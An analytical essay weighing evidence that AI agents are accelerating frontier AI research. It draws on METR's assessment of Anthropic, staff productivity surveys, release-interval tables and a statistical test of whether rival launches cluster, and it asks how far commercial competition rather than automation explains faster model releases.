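By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

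People also still have to step in often. In the six months before the report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research speed, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase isn't all due to agents. It expects overall progress to speed up by less than these individual measures but doesn't estimate by how much.

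### What a fourfold or twelvefold gain in productivity would mean

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Later that year, users of its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

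These estimates are weak evidence. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the results made it sceptical that people can judge the effect on their own work. The estimates may still indicate the direction of change, since the staff gave much higher figures for the newer model.

Faster work by staff also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about 5 times faster for AI progress to double, and suggests that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, implies about 8 times. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean working about 40 times faster.

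The table shows what these figures would imply if progress rose as a fixed power of labour speed. That is a simplification, but it gives an idea of how much the figures differ.

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Progress if staff work 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
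| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

So even if the staff were right about being 12 times as productive, progress might be 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast. Measuring how quickly the models improve is more informative.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published the most detailed outside estimate on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

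| Basis | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times | – |

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

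The result also depends on where the faster period begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports an earlier analysis by Anthropic that ended with Mythos Preview. In that analysis, progress became 1.86 times as fast if the faster period began at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began at Opus 4.6. The later start gives a higher figure because Mythos Preview's unusually high score then has much more influence on the slope.

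METR had scores for several newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so its estimate depended less on Mythos Preview. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could explain the pattern as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible.

METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges it could be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier tasks hasn't sped up as much.

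### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with treating the factors as multiplicative, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't accelerate by increasing its training compute faster than before. This removes one important alternative explanation, but others remain, such as better training methods that people devised without much help from AI. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is therefore a judgement about October 2026, and nobody has measured it directly.

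Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

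Anthropic's published estimates were slightly lower. Its August 2026 Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

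The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace, but according to thezvi it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7 times. These figures all fall within METR's range. The difference between "less than double" and "about double" matters more for Anthropic's safety rules than for the size of the effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

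### A single jump or a continuing loop?

Coding agents could have caused a one-time doubling in the speed of research, after which progress would continue at the new rate. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't prove that there is a strong loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, as described by Globaia, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace stays at double that rate, and four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next. An article in Scheme notes that METR's data fit both possibilities. It adds that a larger training run may have caused much of the jump, and that the true speed-up may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

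In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, and the writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument. Both arguments predate METR's report, so they couldn't account for its scores for unreleased models. The new scores weaken the case that little had changed, but they cover only about a year since the bend, which is too short to show whether the pace is still increasing.

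METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and warns that it may have missed some.

### Has the faster pace come from shorter cycles?

METR measured the growth rate, which could double because the development cycle (T) halves or because the gain per cycle (g) doubles. The closest public substitute for T is the interval between flagship releases. The table combines flagship release dates with the rates of progress for Anthropic and OpenAI. For Anthropic, the gain per release is the rate multiplied by the interval, and the rate also reflects unreleased models.

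| Developer and period | Average interval | Points a year | Gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2024 to September 2025 | 115 days | 15 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to November 2026 | 58 days | 29 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 to August 2025 | 165 days | 16 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to September 2026 | 65 days | 15 | 2.7 |

Anthropic's development cycle seems to have shortened, since the interval between its releases halved while the gain per release stayed almost the same. OpenAI's pattern looks more like the example of 2.5% every 30 days, because its gains per release shrank along with its intervals.

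The two developers' scores come from different versions of the index. OpenAI's figures also exclude its unreleased models, so its internal progress could have sped up more than the table suggests.

### Mollick's claim about the release schedule

Mollick (2026) argued in June that if AI can improve itself even very slightly, developers should start releasing models and products more often. He saw this at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other developer.

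The prediction is reasonable, but a faster schedule can have other causes. Suppose a loop would produce the pattern Mollick describes 80% of the time, and other causes such as competition would produce it 60% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, seeing the pattern should raise the probability of a loop only from 50% to 57%.

GPT-4 came out 1,006 days after GPT-3, but in 2024 OpenAI released a flagship every 156 days on average, an interval about 85% shorter. Anthropic is the only developer with a published figure for how much of its code AI wrote at that time, and the share was still in the low single digits of a percent. If OpenAI's share was even roughly similar, coding agents can't explain this first and largest fall in the time between releases. AI may have helped in other ways, such as by grading answers or generating training examples.

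OpenAI's average then fell by more than half, to 68 days in 2026, as coding agents spread. The timing of this second fall is compatible with a loop, but it doesn't show that the agents caused the drop.

At Anthropic, the intervals between flagship releases shortened before AI took on most of the work. They fell from 249 days at the start of 2025 to 87, 75 and then 55 days by that September. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports an August survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their tasks to Claude. That autumn, several articles reported chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* casts doubt on that claim. Some of the disagreement may be about what to count, because Anthropic's estimates of 90% or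 more include scripts and experimental code that engineers never merge.

Anthropic released a flagship model every 58 days on average in 2026, no faster than in the autumn of 2025, while the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%. The development cycle may still have shortened. Safety tests, pauses and commercial decisions can keep the release interval long even when the work behind it goes faster, so the release schedule is a poor guide to how much AI is helping.

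The comparison between developers is also weaker evidence than it seems. SwiftAlerts found the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, accelerating, but it missed a Meta release, and its count for Google jumped in the second quarter of 2026. All the major developers use AI extensively in their research, so AI assistance would favour Anthropic and OpenAI only if they had better tools or used them more effectively. They may have better tools, since their staff can use strong models months before anyone else.

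But the companies also differ in money, staff and chips. A developer that hires a second team and gives it enough machines can run two cycles in parallel and halve its release interval, even if AI doesn't help. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of these resources would require a developer whose AI tools improved while its other resources stayed the same, and no such developer has existed. METR's approach of following one company over time and checking its compute and headcount comes closer.

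Mollick's later argument, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, relies on both release dates and faster gains in capability, including the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. Those gains are a better sign of a loop than the release schedule, though as with the 2024 acceleration, longer tasks could also result from more reinforcement learning.

The start and finish dates of internal training runs would most directly show whether cycles are getting shorter. The Indian Express gives some finish dates from METR's report. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, or one every month or two. Without the start dates, it is impossible to tell whether each run took one month or six.

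## How much of the release schedule is set by commercial pressure?

A developer whose model falls behind can lose customers within weeks, so it has good reason to release a better one as soon as it can, even if development has not sped up. It may also turn one improvement into several products, or bring a launch forward to beat a rival's.

### Why revenue depends on new models

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A customer who prefers another company's model can stop paying almost at once. Many customers have no long-term contract, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Five of them supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

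In its registration statement, Anthropic wrote that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic filed the statement in October 2026, a month after Wang and Soni of Reuters reviewed a draft.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter", which could mean the second or third quarter of 2026. Much of that share may reflect how fast Anthropic was growing. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up from roughly $4.7 billion in the first (an estimate from the half-year total and the reported growth rate). If customers had kept spending $4.7 billion a quarter on the models they already used, and all spending beyond that had gone to newer ones, the newer models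 would have earned 72% of third-quarter revenue without anyone giving up an old model.

More frequent releases don't guarantee faster growth. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic released models almost twice as often in the second half of 2026 as in the first, yet its quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. thezvi links the slowdown to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to an impressive rival model, GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions problems with Fable's data-retention rules and a possible seasonal dip. Growth of 145% a quarter would have been hard to sustain in any case.

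OpenAI told prospective investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It also said that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage. A company raising money has a motive to make such claims, but they fit what happened at Anthropic over the same months.

### How quickly customers switch

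Vercel sells developers access to many companies' models through one service and publishes data on how long customers stay with a model. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* summarises Vercel's November 2026 report. More than half of language-model requests went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten. Among teams that switched models, four in five chose a newer one and six in ten chose one from a different company.

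Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that a model's usage peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. If that rate holds, usage would fall to half its peak ten weeks after release, which is about OpenAI's average interval between flagships in 2026, and to 8% of its peak after six months. On these figures, a developer that released a model only twice a year would lose most of its usage between releases.

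The half-life is partly a result of the fast schedule, because customers leave when something better comes out. If every developer slowed down, each model would probably keep its customers for longer, but a developer that slowed down alone would not get this benefit.

Vercel's customers also aren't typical, because its service exists to make switching easy. Vercel gains if companies believe they need to switch often. By contrast, in Kim's study of open-source projects, only 8% of replacements for retired models came from a different company.

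Large companies may find it harder to switch providers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that they have built Claude Code so deeply into their software testing and compliance systems that a better rival model won't lead them to replace it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were together spending about nine times as much a year later, even counting those who had cut back or left. Some of these customers may also have been adding rival models.

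Many customers also want a cheap model more than the best one. Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's, went to models that weren't state of the art. On Vercel's platform, open models processed 56% of tokens but received 14% of spending (Cawley, 2026, *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*). Developers therefore have a reason to release cheaper models as well as better ones.

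### What developers, analysts and buyers say

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC on 3 September 2026 that developers were all speeding up their releases. That week Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had each launched a model within three days. Altman said this was partly because everyone was back from summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which summarises CNBC's report.

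Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence, because developers compete for the same budgets and want to show that they are keeping up. Noah Faro of the start-up Farsight suggested that developers might learn of each other's plans because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers and can watch how much is available, and because rumours spread quickly.

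Two analysts gave Sullivan commercial explanations for release schedules. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner said that developers time releases to protect market share, win business customers or influence investors. Arnal Dayaratna of IDC cited a better understanding of what customers want and pressure from open models. He questioned whether developers were seeing real effects from self-improving AI yet.

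Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had to show, before their planned stock-market listings, that their spending could repeatedly produce improvements. Regular releases help to show this, but he also asked whether they bring lasting profits or only shorten each model's life.

Buyers have trouble keeping up with new releases. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. Suresh Vasudevan of Clockwork Systems said that if his company wanted to compare ten models for a task, it might test only five. This limits the reward for frequent releases, since customers are unlikely to adopt a model they never test.

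### The "code red" of December 2025

In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap between any two of its flagships.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't create GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, because less than two weeks passed between them. It could have brought forward the launch of a model that was nearly ready, but it hasn't published its original launch date.

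Bringing one launch forward doesn't shorten the average interval for long. If OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days early, the gap before it became ten days shorter and the gap after it ten days longer. GPT-5.4 followed 84 days later, so the two gaps averaged 57 days either way. To keep the average low, a developer has to finish new models more often or release more of the versions it already makes.

### Do rivals' releases bunch together?

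If competition affects launch dates, OpenAI and Anthropic should release models close together more often than they would by chance. The result depends on which models count, so it helps to fix the list first. From 1 January to 22 September 2026, a period of 265 days, a broad list includes:

- **Anthropic (seven launches):** Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1
- **OpenAI (six launches):** GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna together

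The days within two days of an OpenAI launch add up to 6 × 5 = 30, or 11% of the period. If Anthropic chose its dates at random, about 7 × 0.11 = 0.8 of its launches would fall on one of those days. (Adding the cheaper Sonnet 5, for a total of eight, would raise this to 0.9.)

Three of the seven releases came within two days of a rival model's. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February, Fable 5.1 came out two days before GPT-6 Astra in September, and Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

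The next table shows how much the result changes with the assumptions. The last column gives the probability of at least that many matches by chance.

| Test | Expected matches | Actual matches | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list, within two days | 0.8 | 3 | 4% |
| Same, allowing for usual launch days | 1.1 | 3 | 8% |
| Broad list, within one day | 0.5 | 2 | 8% |
| Flagships only, within two days | 0.4 | 1 | 32% |

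Of the 13 launches, 12 were on a Tuesday or Thursday, so two launches in the same week are very likely to be within two days of each other even if neither company is watching the other. The second row allows for this. The last row uses the stricter flagship list from the earlier table of releases, which has five Anthropic models and four OpenAI models in this period. Of these, only Fable 5.1 and Astra match.

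This is weak evidence that the two companies influence each other's dates. Releases can also bunch together for other reasons, such as holidays and conferences. 新智元 reports that four Chinese developers released flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival. Companies might want to finish their work before the break. 新智元 also notes that OpenAI's developer conference was due a week after the 22 September launches.

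Competition can also spread releases out, since a developer may avoid releasing a model on a day when a competitor will get all the attention. Releases that are not clustered could therefore still be timed in response to competitors.

Developers may also time releases around a rival's other news. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* suggests that OpenAI wanted to undercut Anthropic in front of investors. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI released the model when it was ready, since it had shelved the previous version in September and an outside tester delivered its final report on the new one only four days before launch.

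### Are more of the releases cheaper versions?

If marketing is inflating the number of releases, a growing share of them should be cheaper, specialised or repriced models. OpenAI's releases in two periods of 2026 fit this prediction.

| Period in 2026 | Flagships | Other models | Flagships' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February to 5 May | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 September to 17 November | 2 | 7 | 22% |

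The total of five for the first period comes from Wondrasek's *The Model Release Treadmill*, a company blog that may have missed minor versions. The count for the second period comes from OpenAI's changelog. The seven models in the second period that weren't flagships were five cheaper Sol, Luna and Terra versions and two models for biology and cybersecurity. Both periods had the same number of flagships, so the whole increase came from other models.

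Google's naming invites similar suspicion. TMTPost lists four Gemini 4 models between late September and late November (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) and reports that internet users joke that Google is trying to complete the periodic table. It calls the wider trend "release inflation".

A cheaper model can still be a technical advance. Sullivan gives Opus 5.5 as an example of repackaging, though he also reports Anthropic's claims that it matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Yeni Şafak reports that Opus prices fell by 20%. If both figures are right, Opus 5.5 also needs about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), which a price cut alone wouldn't explain. In October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available.

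The four healthcare products that OpenAI added to its changelog in November are at the other extreme, as they apparently had no new weights. The flagship share therefore shows that product lines are growing, but not how many of the additional releases are only marketing.

### Opus 5.5 and the call to slow down

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly.

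According to Dagens PS, Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction in its launch announcement, explaining that the call concerned later models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic expected developers to be able to train such models soon, and considered existing safety measures inadequate for them.

The explanation is coherent, and Opus 5.5 must have been almost finished when Amodei published his essay. Holding it back would have delayed a product without undoing any training. But releasing it still helps later models arrive sooner. The revenue pays for more computing power, and Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 system card that AI was already making the company's progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

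Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone shows how competition limits its choices. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Wang and Soni report that analysts and experts doubt any leading developer would slow down and risk giving its rivals an advantage.

Commercial pressure doesn't always decide the schedule, however. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up an October flagship release, even though it was trying to raise money.

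### Competition can also make development faster

Competition may shorten both the time it takes to make a model and the time a finished model waits for release. Developers that fear losing customers have more reason to hire researchers, buy chips and build better tools. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express.

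Competition also gives AI companies a reason to use AI to build AI. thezvi reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that its models improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If so, competition would speed up releases partly through this loop, and evidence that either one speeds up releases wouldn't count against the other.

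A simple model shows why release dates alone can't separate the two. Suppose that:

- preparing each release costs K
- the developer's best internal model improves by g points a day
- each point by which the public model lags behind the internal one costs the developer c a day in lost business.

If the developer releases a model every T days, the public model lags by gT ÷ 2 points on average. The total daily cost is

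K ÷ T + cgT ÷ 2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2K ÷ (cg)).

If a release costs $50 million, each point of lag costs $1 million a day, and the internal model improves by 0.04 points a day (about 15 a year), the best interval between releases is 50 days. It falls to 25 days if either competition makes each point of lag four times as costly or the internal model improves four times as fast.

OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 165 days before GPT-5 to 65 days afterwards, while its public models kept improving at about 15 points a year. If its internal progress was equally steady, the cost of preparing a release divided by the cost of lagging behind (K ÷ c) must have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier value. Stronger competition could have raised the cost of lagging behind, or changes such as automated testing could have made preparation cheaper. If OpenAI's unreleased models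 were improving faster than its public ones, a smaller change in these costs would explain the shorter interval.
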